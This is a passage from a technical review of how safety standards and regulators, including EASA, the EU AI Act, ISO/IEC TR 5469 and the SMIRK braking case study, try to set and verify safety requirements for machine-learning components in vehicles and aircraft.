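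The standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in a first SAE ballot that ended in April 2025, planned a second ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. That date probably means "by the end of the year", since the page also gives 31 December 2024 for a taxonomy that the committee dates to 12 December. EUROCAE expects the supporting information and use cases in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to work without official examples.

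### What EASA means by learning assurance

In the meantime, EASA has published its own guidance, a March 2024 concept paper that sets objectives for two kinds of application. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person and may act automatically under that person's oversight. The agency describes the objectives as usable but not definitive. It can still apply them to a particular project through a certification review item, a document it uses to settle novel questions with an applicant.

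The central idea is learning assurance, defined in a passage quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues as planned and systematic actions to show that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected". The machine-learning constituent must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means performing as well on new inputs as on those used in development. EASA depicts the process as a W. The outer V is the conventional one, with requirements down one side and verification up the other, and a second V inside it covers data, training and checks on the trained model.

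The inner V begins with the constituent's operational design domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers must also use this domain to guide how they select, collect and prepare the data. For the traffic-warning system, the domain might list distances, aircraft types, sun angles and kinds of cloud, and the developers would then look for images of each. This partly makes up for the missing specification because it defines which inputs the network must handle, although it cannot define what makes a group of pixels an aircraft.

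EASA numbers its objectives for data management (DM) and learning management (LM). Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main ones as follows.

| Objectives | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define data quality requirements, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify the data against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Define performance metrics and validate the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
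| LM-03 | Identify the training environment, and qualify it if the safety argument relies on it |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on generalisation |
| LM-06 | Document every change made when moving the model to the aircraft's computer, and show that it does not degrade behaviour |

LM-06 is the closest to ordinary engineering, because developers can run both versions of the network on the same inputs and compare the outputs. LM-04 is much harder. A generalisation bound is a statement of the form

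$$\Pr\left(R \le \hat{R} + \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the error rate measured during development, $R$ is the error rate on new inputs from the same source, $\varepsilon$ is a margin, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the statement is false. If the measured rate is 2%, the margin is 1% and $\delta$ is 0.001, the applicant can claim an error rate of at most 3% with 99.9% confidence. For many such bounds, the margin shrinks with more data and widens with model complexity. For a very large network, the calculated limit can exceed 100%, which is useless to the authority because no error rate can be higher than 100%.

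Even a tight bound limits only the average error rate over inputs like those in the data, so the applicant still needs a separate argument to connect LM-04 to the hazard assessment.

EASA is as cautious as the draft standard. At first it will accept only supervised learning done before installation, and it will not accept any constituent that includes items at DAL A or B. Applicants also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, the agency expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

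### What the MLEAP project tried

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find workable methods for meeting its learning assurance objectives. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied whether data are representative, whether performance carries over to new inputs, and whether models and learning algorithms are robust.

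EASA's *MLEAP* summary of May 2024 describes three use cases, with data and models from Airbus or open sources. One system transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, noise or speed of speech. Another detects dents and lightning damage in images of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third uses a neural network to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its target was a complete fit, because the tables supply the right answer.

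The first two targets show that a performance figure can be very different from a safety requirement. A ten-word instruction with one wrong word meets the 10% target. If that word is a greeting, the error has no effect, but if it is a digit in the assigned altitude, the aircraft may climb into another's path. The contractors raise the same problem about the 95% accuracy target, asking what the figure means and how the errors in the other 5% are distributed.

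The team reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. They tried methods on small datasets, then on larger ones resembling the use cases, and finally on the use cases themselves. Some methods gave useful information about tables and images, but the attempt with speech did not produce helpful results. Ideally, a method would measure the influence of one factor at a time, but none isolated even a subset of the factors, so experts need to interpret the results carefully. An applicant can use such methods to find gaps in a dataset, but no tool the team tested would give an authority a representativeness score to compare with a threshold.

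**Generalisation.** For moderately sized networks, the bounds were precise enough to support confidence that test results would hold on new data. They were inconclusive for deep networks, which computer vision, the industry's most wanted use of machine learning, mainly relies on. The review also warns against misreading such bounds. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant relying on one could choose the worse of two networks. In the ACAS Xu case, two attempts to correct for unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation. The contractors recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulations and analysis of individual errors.

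The contractors compared statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness, and they recommend combining all three. Statistical methods measure performance on large samples of disturbed inputs, but there are far too many possible images for any sample to cover. Formal methods prove that the output stays within limits, but mostly only for inputs close to a given example, and many of the tools are still academic. Empirical methods, such as field trials, show how the complete system behaves but provide less confidence, so the contractors suggest them for less critical uses.

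These results come from a contractor whose parent company, Airbus, builds aircraft, and EASA states that they do not necessarily reflect its views. This hardly weakens the negative findings, since Airbus had good reason to want the methods to work. The positive findings deserve more caution. The summary calls the data results encouraging and says the experiments confirm that EASA's robustness requirements can be applied, but this does not show that models meeting them will fail less often in service.

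The contractors report a large gap between experimental results and real-world expectations. They want the model's requirements to be derived from system-level safety requirements, so that its error does not exceed "the system's tolerance limit". In the summary, the system's engineers supply that limit. For a damage detector, however well the network is trained, those engineers would still have to work out how large a missed dent can be, how often one occurs and whether the next inspection would find it in time.

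### A first agreement in the United States

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at Collins Aerospace, which employs one of them. Collins deliberately chose a function with low criticality (DAL D), Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. It replaced the function's slow conventional algorithm with a compact neural network.

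Collins described the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process to the FAA, and provided the results of testing it against the function's requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle novel questions in a single project.

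The case shows that an authority can accept a new kind of evidence without first rewriting its rules. It is also about as easy as such a case can be. The pilot can ignore a poor suggestion, and developers could in principle use the existing algorithm that the network replaces to calculate the right altitude for any test input. No algorithm can supply the right answer for a camera image of a distant aircraft, so the agreement is a weak precedent for perception.

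Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency could certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. He added that safety assessment would continue once the system was in service.

### The state of the European rules

EASA began turning its guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems and deals with AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Halldale's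 *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intends to limit the criticality of applications at first and to bar continuous learning in safety-related systems.

The notice is a general framework, and a second proposal is meant to apply it to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic, among others. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first notice closed in March, but as of 10 September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

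The guidance is growing faster than the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge. It also explores Level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent. These additions widen the scope considerably before anyone has settled how to show that a deep network trained on labelled images generalises well enough. Level 3 systems may also have no pilot to disregard a bad suggestion, which was the protection the Collins case relied on.

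In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) outlined what it currently expects of machine learning. It acknowledges that requirements may not describe the behaviour of a learned system as fully as that of a conventional one. It expects controls on how data is collected, selected and labelled, and on the data's quality and representativeness. It also expects verification that the model performs appropriately, generalises and is robust, followed by monitoring in service for degraded performance and changes in the data. All of this must have "a clear link to the aviation safety assessment".

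The paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how their evidence is linked to that assessment, but does not describe what a satisfactory answer would contain.

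## What the EU AI Act and cross-sector standards ask

The car and aircraft documents each apply to one industry, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI in nearly every industry. Some international standards also apply across sectors. The Act is too broad to contain a test procedure for every product, so it requires systems to have properties such as accuracy and robustness, and relies on technical standards for the methods.

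In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) describe how European product laws set safety objectives and general requirements, while standards specify the procedures, tests and threshold values for meeting them. For a circular saw, the law might require a guard that keeps hands away from the blade, and a standard might give the minimum distance between guard and blade in millimetres. Anyone can check that distance with a ruler, and it is clearly connected to the hazard because it is based on how far a person's fingers can reach through the guard. A threshold for a learned component would need an equally clear connection to the hazard.

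Manufacturers do not have to use harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. But a product that complies with one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A manufacturer that does not use a harmonised standard has to prove compliance itself.

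### Which products must comply

The Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and the law for that sector requires an outside body to assess the product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that software that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

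An annex to the Act lists the sector laws in two groups. Products covered by Section A, which include medical devices, lifts and toys, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products covered by Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect only through the sector's own rules. The maker of the braking car therefore does not have to comply directly with the Act's accuracy article. In aviation, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components, which leaves the Commission considerable freedom.

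A program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays would normally fall under Section A, so it makes a better example here than the car.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, identifies the known and foreseeable risks, takes measures against them and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final version requires them to do so only as far as is technically feasible through design and development.

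The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires providers to test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers must therefore set an acceptance criterion before the test, which makes it harder to choose a pass mark that fits the results. However, a provider that has already run informal tests will know roughly what its system can achieve.

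The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through redundancy and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against tampering with the training data and against inputs designed to cause a mistake.

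The word "appropriate" leaves the provider to choose both the metric and the level. Suppose one in fifty people who come for screening has tuberculosis. Overall accuracy is a poor metric here, because a program that calls everyone healthy is right 98% of the time but finds nobody who is ill. The provider might instead measure the share of ill people that the program finds. If that share is 95%, the program misses, on average, 10 of the 200 ill people among 10,000 screened. In a district where one in ten is ill, it misses 50 per 10,000 screened, but the instructions for use would show 95% in both places.

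Whether 10 or 50 missed patients is acceptable depends on the clinic's circumstances, such as whether a radiologist also reads the X-rays and how soon the next screening is. A provider could reasonably read the two articles together and call a level of accuracy appropriate if the remaining risk is acceptable. But neither article gives a method for relating accuracy to risk.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, attribute the missing metrics and thresholds to the Act's breadth, since a single law has to cover every kind of AI system. Lawmakers partly acknowledged this gap in Article 15, which tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Legal scholars have also tried to clarify what "appropriate" means. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, for example, proposes conceptual tests for appropriate risk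 mitigation. Such tests may help an authority reject a careless choice, but the miss rate for a tuberculosis program would still have to come from clinical data.

Wolny and colleagues raise the more basic objection that neither the AI Act nor the EU's machinery law contains a structured argument for why a product that meets all the requirements is safe. This objection would remain even if a standard specified every test in detail.

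### The late standards and the later dates

In May 2023 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request to write the missing detail. Tamponi and colleagues report that the request calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including test procedures. Where a standard cannot cover every use, it must at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them. The deadline was 30 April 2025, but as of November 2025 the bodies expected to finish in early 2026.

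In *Review of EU and international standards*, a survey for an EU research project, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) found that two important documents were still being drafted in February 2026. One is a framework for trustworthy AI (prEN 18229), with general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular applications. The other explains how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems. Votes were scheduled for 2 September 2026 on the vision document and 30 September on the framework. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission lists it in the Official Journal, so even if the votes took place on time, providers could hardly rely on either document before the end of 2026.

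The computer vision document is meant to provide metrics and guidance on choosing, applying and interpreting them. This would help a hospital compare two tuberculosis-detection programs whose makers now measure accuracy differently. The document's published scope does not mention minimum scores.

The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and law enforcement, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to link the dates to the readiness of the supporting measures, but the final text has fixed dates. Manufacturers can therefore plan, but the standards may still be unfinished when the duties apply to them in 2028.

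Many products will not have to comply even then. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A tuberculosis program first sold in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without an assessment under Article 15. This may also discourage improvements, because a company that redesigns a weak detector could lose the exemption.

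Missing standards also affect who assesses the product. Some sector laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product in Section A can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Without them, an outside body has to decide whether the system's accuracy is appropriate, and it has no agreed figure to use either.

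### Machinery and medical devices

Wolny and colleagues, writing when machinery was still in Section A, use the example of a camera system that detects people near a machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, explicitly requires an outside assessment for safety components that continue to learn in use. A network that stays fixed after training might also need one if no harmonised standard existed for the product. Whether the Act treated the camera system as high-risk could therefore depend on how soon a harmonised standard became available.

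The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so the maker of a saw with a camera will have one law to consult instead of two. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI, reflecting those in the AI Act, to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a product that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards will also get the presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation.

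Medical devices stayed in Section A in the July 2026 text, so the tuberculosis program must comply with both laws. A single assessment under the medical device rules will cover the AI requirements, and the manufacturer can manage the AI risks within its existing risk management system. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify which of the Act's duties may be limited because a sector law already gives equivalent or better protection.

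It will be hard to judge whether the medical device rules and the AI Act set equivalent requirements for accuracy and robustness. The medical device rules require software to be reliable and to perform in line with its intended use, while the AI Act requires an appropriate level of both. Neither requirement is numerical, so the Commission would have to compare what manufacturers do in practice to comply with each law.

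### Functional safety standards for AI

Engineers who work with the general standard IEC 61508 can consult a separate document on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. According to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

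The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can use Class I technology under existing functional safety standards because it is simple or transparent enough to develop and review with them. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for achieving them, and can use the technology once they have applied those methods. Nobody knows a suitable set of methods for Class III, so the report offers no basis for relying on it to reduce risk.

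A second scale describes how the system uses AI. The examples below are for a saw.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network stops the blade when it sees a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but does not make its decisions | A network checks whether a safety sensor is working properly |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions in the function developed | A tool helps engineers to design or test the safety software |
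| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network feeds in the wood, and its errors make people reach towards the blade more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and securely separated from it | A network on another computer sorts the finished boards |

Engineers read the two scales together. At level D, the AI needs no special safety measures, whatever its class, because the separation protects the safety function. At A1, a Class II network needs the full set of additional methods, and there is no accepted way to use a Class III network. This gives designers a reason to move AI out of the safety function where they can. For example, if a conventional light curtain stops the blade, the network can do a less critical job.

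Under the scheme, a team could put a deep network for detecting hands in Class II because methods exist for checking its data and testing its robustness, or in Class III because nobody has shown that those methods make missed detections rare enough.

A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to turn this material into requirements. Part 1 covers properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, with details on machine learning. In February 2026 Mavroyiannos and colleagues listed it as a newly registered project with no date for a vote. Wolny and colleagues note that neither TR 5469 nor TS 22440 uses safety cases, although ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 both do. An engineer using TR 5469 or TS 22440 would therefore need another source for how to argue that the chosen methods are sufficient.

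### What ISO/IEC 24029 standardises

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers only the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021), a technical report, surveys existing assessment methods, which it groups as statistical, formal and empirical, and lists performance metrics to use with them. The MLEAP contractors compared the same three kinds of method for aviation. Part 2 (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods.

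Tamponi and colleagues call Part 1 a harmonised standard, but Mavroyiannos and colleagues list both parts as non-harmonised and optional for the AI Act. The second description is more plausible, because Part 1 is a survey of methods and contains no requirements for a product to meet. A planned Part 3 is expected to cover assessment methods for adversarial inputs and for changes in the data between training and use.

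According to Tamponi and colleagues, Part 1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No test can cover every circumstance, so the user has to choose which disturbances to apply, how strong to make them, which aspect of performance to measure and how large a drop to tolerate.

These choices can differ greatly even between similar products. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used the same general type of network to detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides and tested the network with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it could still recognise signs of tuberculosis in a different population, using X-rays from the United States. Both studies measured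 how well the network separated ill from healthy patients before and after the attacks or the change of population.

Both tests could count as robustness assessments, but a good result in one would be little evidence of a good result in the other. Adversarial attacks on the tuberculosis network would not show whether it works on American patients. Standard methods make each kind of result easier to reproduce, but the manufacturer must first work out which changes the product will meet in use and which could lead to harm.

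### A living repository or a fixed text

Tamponi and colleagues want standards to give more help with that step. They propose a small set of general standards for principles and terms, and more detailed standards for each domain. A medical standard, for instance, would list the disturbances that matter for medical images, with their causes and suggested countermeasures. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository that links current test methods, benchmarks and their limitations to particular risks. Providers could propose new methods and share their experience, but these contributions would be for information only until the bodies updated the official recommendations.

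Their main reason is that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while the European standards have already taken more than three years. A fixed document might therefore commit manufacturers to a test that researchers have since shown to be weak. Shared experience would also be useful, since a company could learn that a test had failed to reveal a problem in another company's product.

In a report that Tamponi and colleagues discuss, the Commission's Joint Research Centre instead prefers a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors and are clear and prescriptive enough for practical use. It would add requirements for a single sector only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a standard can be both this general and this specific, and robustness is a good reason to doubt it.

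There is still a strong case for fixed texts. A manufacturer may need years to develop and certify a medical device, and has to know at the start which evidence the assessor will accept. An assessor can treat two competitors equally only by holding them to the same edition. A repository that accepts proposals from providers could also fill up with the tests that their products pass most easily. It would also need regular maintenance to stay current. The OECD already runs a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as out of date.

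The two approaches can work together if a dated standard sets out what a manufacturer must demonstrate, including how it derived its threshold from the hazard, and the repository holds the current methods for demonstrating it. The repository would be most valuable if it recorded failures in use alongside earlier test results, because these records could show which tests predict harm. Tamponi and colleagues propose sharing experience in general but do not ask for this comparison.

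The table compares the frameworks for cars, aircraft and AI in general.

| Framework | Requires an ML safety requirement? | Names methods? | Sets a threshold? | Explains how results support the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No, only requirements for software in general | Yes, but many do not work for networks | No failure rate for software | Yes, by tracing tests to requirements, which assumes a full specification |
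| ISO 21448 | No, its targets apply to the vehicle's behaviour | Yes, analyses and scenario tests | No, it gives principles for choosing one | Partly, for the vehicle as a whole |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Yes, as a selection to choose from | No | It requires traceability and an argument, but gives no method for deriving the figures |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | Not as a separate step | It lists problems to address | No | It requires a justification, which the manufacturer supplies |
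| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 (draft) | Yes, for the machine learning constituent | It sets objectives | No, the applicant proposes thresholds | Partly, system-level requirements guide the thresholds |
| EASA concept paper | Yes | It sets objectives, and MLEAP tried out methods | No | EASA expects a clear link to the safety assessment, but does not describe one |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | No, it names properties | No, it leaves them to standards | No, the provider must set one before testing | No |
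| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No, it is informative | Yes | No | No, the user judges whether the methods suffice |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 (draft) | It is to set requirements for AI in safety functions | Yes, within its planned scope | Not in its published scope | Not in its published scope, and it does not use safety cases |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2 | No | Yes, for robustness | No | No |

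## Deriving a safety requirement for a learned component

ISO/PAS 8800, EASA's concept paper and the draft aviation standard all call for ML safety requirements, which restate a safety requirement in terms that developers can build and test a learned component against. For the detector in the braking car, such a requirement might limit how often the detector misses a person in the car's path at specified distances and in specified lighting conditions.

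A performance target and an ML safety requirement can have the same wording but differ in the reason for the number. "The detector must find 95% of pedestrians" is a performance target if the team chose 95% because a rival product achieves it, or because its own network reached 96% last month. It is an ML safety requirement if someone can show that the risk to pedestrians stays tolerable when the detector misses the other 5%.

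Developers also write data requirements, for example that the training images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Process requirements govern how people work, and might require engineers who did not train the network to run the final tests. These requirements make a good detector more likely, but they don't limit how many people it may miss.

### From the hazard down to a single image

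The figures below for the braking car are invented, but a real team would have to take the same steps. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. Suppose the car may fail this way at most once in a million hours of driving. The camera, controller and brakes can fail too, so the engineers give the detector half of the allowance, or one failure to brake in two million hours.

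Next they work out how far away the detector must recognise a person. On a wet road, the car might lose 5 metres per second of speed every second. From 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{16.7^2}{2 \times 5} \approx 28 \text{ metres}$$

The controller's 1.2-second threshold would start braking at only 20 metres. If the camera takes ten images a second and the engineers want the detector to have five chances at detection, they must add half a second, or about 8 metres. The detector therefore has to work from about 36 metres.

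The permitted miss rate per encounter depends on how often the car has to brake for someone on its own. Drivers usually brake first, so suppose this happens once in 1,000 hours. Two million hours then contain 2,000 encounters, and the detector may fail in one of them. If the car had to brake on its own once in 100 hours, the limit would be one miss in 20,000 encounters, so the engineers need good traffic data for this step.

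The last step converts the limit on failures per encounter into a limit on misses per image. The car fails to brake in time if the detector misses the person in all five images. Let $p$ be the share of images in which it misses a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is $p^5$, and $p$ can be as high as 22%. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a given person in all five images or in none, the chance is $p$, which must then not exceed 0.05%, a limit more than 400 times stricter.

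The same problem appears when engineers start from a measured miss rate and work upwards. At 7% per image, the results are as follows.

| How the misses fall | Chance of missing five images in a row | Missed braking caused by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $0.07^5 \approx 0.0000017$ | Once in about 600 million hours |
| Fully correlated | 0.07 | Once in about 14,000 hours |

The limit is once in two million hours, so the same detector is about 300 times better than it needs to be if its misses are independent, and 140 times worse if they are fully correlated. Real detectors lie somewhere in between, but a small amount of correlation is enough to exceed the limit. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of pedestrians and misses the rest independently in about 6% of images. The average miss rate is still 7%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all five images is about 1%,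 which is twenty times what the limit allows.

Misses in successive images are likely to be somewhat correlated because the images show the same coat in the same light. The engineers would therefore do better to limit misses per encounter and to test the detector on sequences of images. A per-image figure is useful mainly for comparing versions of a network during development.

### The SMIRK requirements

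Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the requirements, code, data and test results for SMIRK, an emergency braking system, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately easy, limited to a rural road in clear daylight with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects objects that look unlike the training images, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

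At the system level, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians, and the "only if" rules out ghost braking, or braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but also as easier to control because the driver can still brake. A driver has almost no chance of counteracting ghost braking.

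The team then required the detector to find pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and produce no more than 0.1 false positives per 100 images. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. In 99% of sequences of five successive images, it must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. It must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least ten images a second.

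Most of these numbers came from earlier research. The team adapted requirements from a study of pedestrian detection at crossings, partly so that other researchers could compare the two systems. It took the 93% from a worked example in a guide to ML safety cases, then checked that SMIRK could work with it, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Another paper inspired the 7% and the limit on false positives. The four-second threshold came from an earlier braking system, and the team confirmed it by calculating braking distances. (A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which probably explains the 80-metre limit.)

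Of these figures, the four seconds is most clearly connected to a collision. The team rated the severity and controllability of both hazards but gave no tolerable rate for either, so it had no basis for deriving the 7%. The 93% and the 7% are therefore closer to performance targets than to ML safety requirements, although the documents place them under a safety requirement. Using such targets was reasonable for a research demonstrator meant to show what a complete safety case looks like, but a car maker would need its own derivation before reusing the figures.

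### How the SMIRK detector performed

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed three simulated people who were not in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The table shows the results for the detector alone and with the safety cage.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
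| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its cage meets every requirement. It meets the limits they tested against, but it does not meet all the limits as first written, with or without the cage. Without the cage, the detector produces twice the permitted number of false positives. With the cage, 2.3% of sequences contain two or more misses. The written requirement allows 1%, but they tested against 3%. The change may be a slip, but deciding which limit is right requires knowing how the percentage of such sequences relates to collisions.

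The cage also reduces one hazard while increasing the other. It cut the false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 and raised the misses from 210 to 2,972, a factor of about fourteen each way. All the added misses occurred within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to recover, and 92% of them involved the construction worker. The overall miss rate stayed well below 7%, so a team that looked only at that rate would not have noticed these added misses.

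The misses also cluster in time. With the cage, the system missed the pedestrian in about 2% of the images that showed one within 80 metres. (The 94.4% in the table is lower than 98% because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian.) If those misses were independent, about 0.37% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but the measured share is six times that.

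The clustering is probably due in part to a rule that once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it regardless of later images. Wrongly rejecting a person once could therefore keep the car from braking for them at all.

The false-positive figure has a different weakness. The testers counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered together. A badly drawn box around a real child therefore counted as a false positive, even though braking for that child would be right. About half of the detector's 330 false positives were of this kind, and the rest were pyramids. The cage rejected every pyramid and cube, so the measured rate of true ghost braking was zero. But the simulator contained only scripted objects, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of non-pedestrians were very limited.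 The result is weak evidence of how often a real car would brake for a deer or a road sign.

The team also ran the complete system through 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, including four with the construction worker, but hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car barely slowed before the impact. The detector had met its requirement. The vehicle's risk calculation needs to count collisions like these separately, because no improvement in the detector would prevent them.

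### Tracing a requirement upwards

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed research on how to write such requirements. They focused on two guides from their own university, York: SACE, which covers a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS, which covers a learned component and was used by Borg's team. Both guides require developers to produce ML safety requirements, but neither explains in detail how to write them, judge whether they are good enough or demonstrate their link to the level above. Hawkins, the lead author of both guides, had no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

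The survey found few concrete methods for tracing requirements. One group of researchers links six kinds of system model in a matrix but does not discuss the reasons for the links. Two other researchers propose replacing detailed requirements with the training dataset, the network's architecture and its training settings. An assessor would then have a record of what the developers used, but no reason to think those choices were sufficient.

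Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest adding to each link a satisfaction argument, a written explanation of why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. In the braking car example, an engineer writing the argument that links "7% of images" to "one encounter in 2,000" would have to state how misses cluster, and would quickly find out whether the team had any data on that. The method can expose a weak step, but the team still has to take the measurements needed to fix it.

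The survey also warns against treating recall, the share of real objects (such as pedestrians) that a detector finds, as a measure of safety. Recall counts every miss equally, but missing a speed limit sign matters less on an empty motorway than on a busy one. Some researchers have therefore tried to weight errors by their consequences.

### Linking perception errors to risk

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) derives the weighting from a risk function, which estimates how much a given perception error reduces the safety of the complete system, including its controller. The method adds this risk to the training loss and generates extra training data where errors are most dangerous. In a camera-based system that helps aircraft avoid each other, it reduced collision risk by 37% compared with a baseline.

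That is strong evidence that some errors matter more than others and that developers can train a network accordingly. The result is relative, though, so an authority would still need to know the baseline risk before deciding whether the remaining 63% was tolerable. The weighting is also specific to one system. If engineers changed the controller, the same error could become more or less dangerous, and they would have to recalculate the risk function.

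Salay and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the crash rate itself. For each hazard, they multiply three probabilities:

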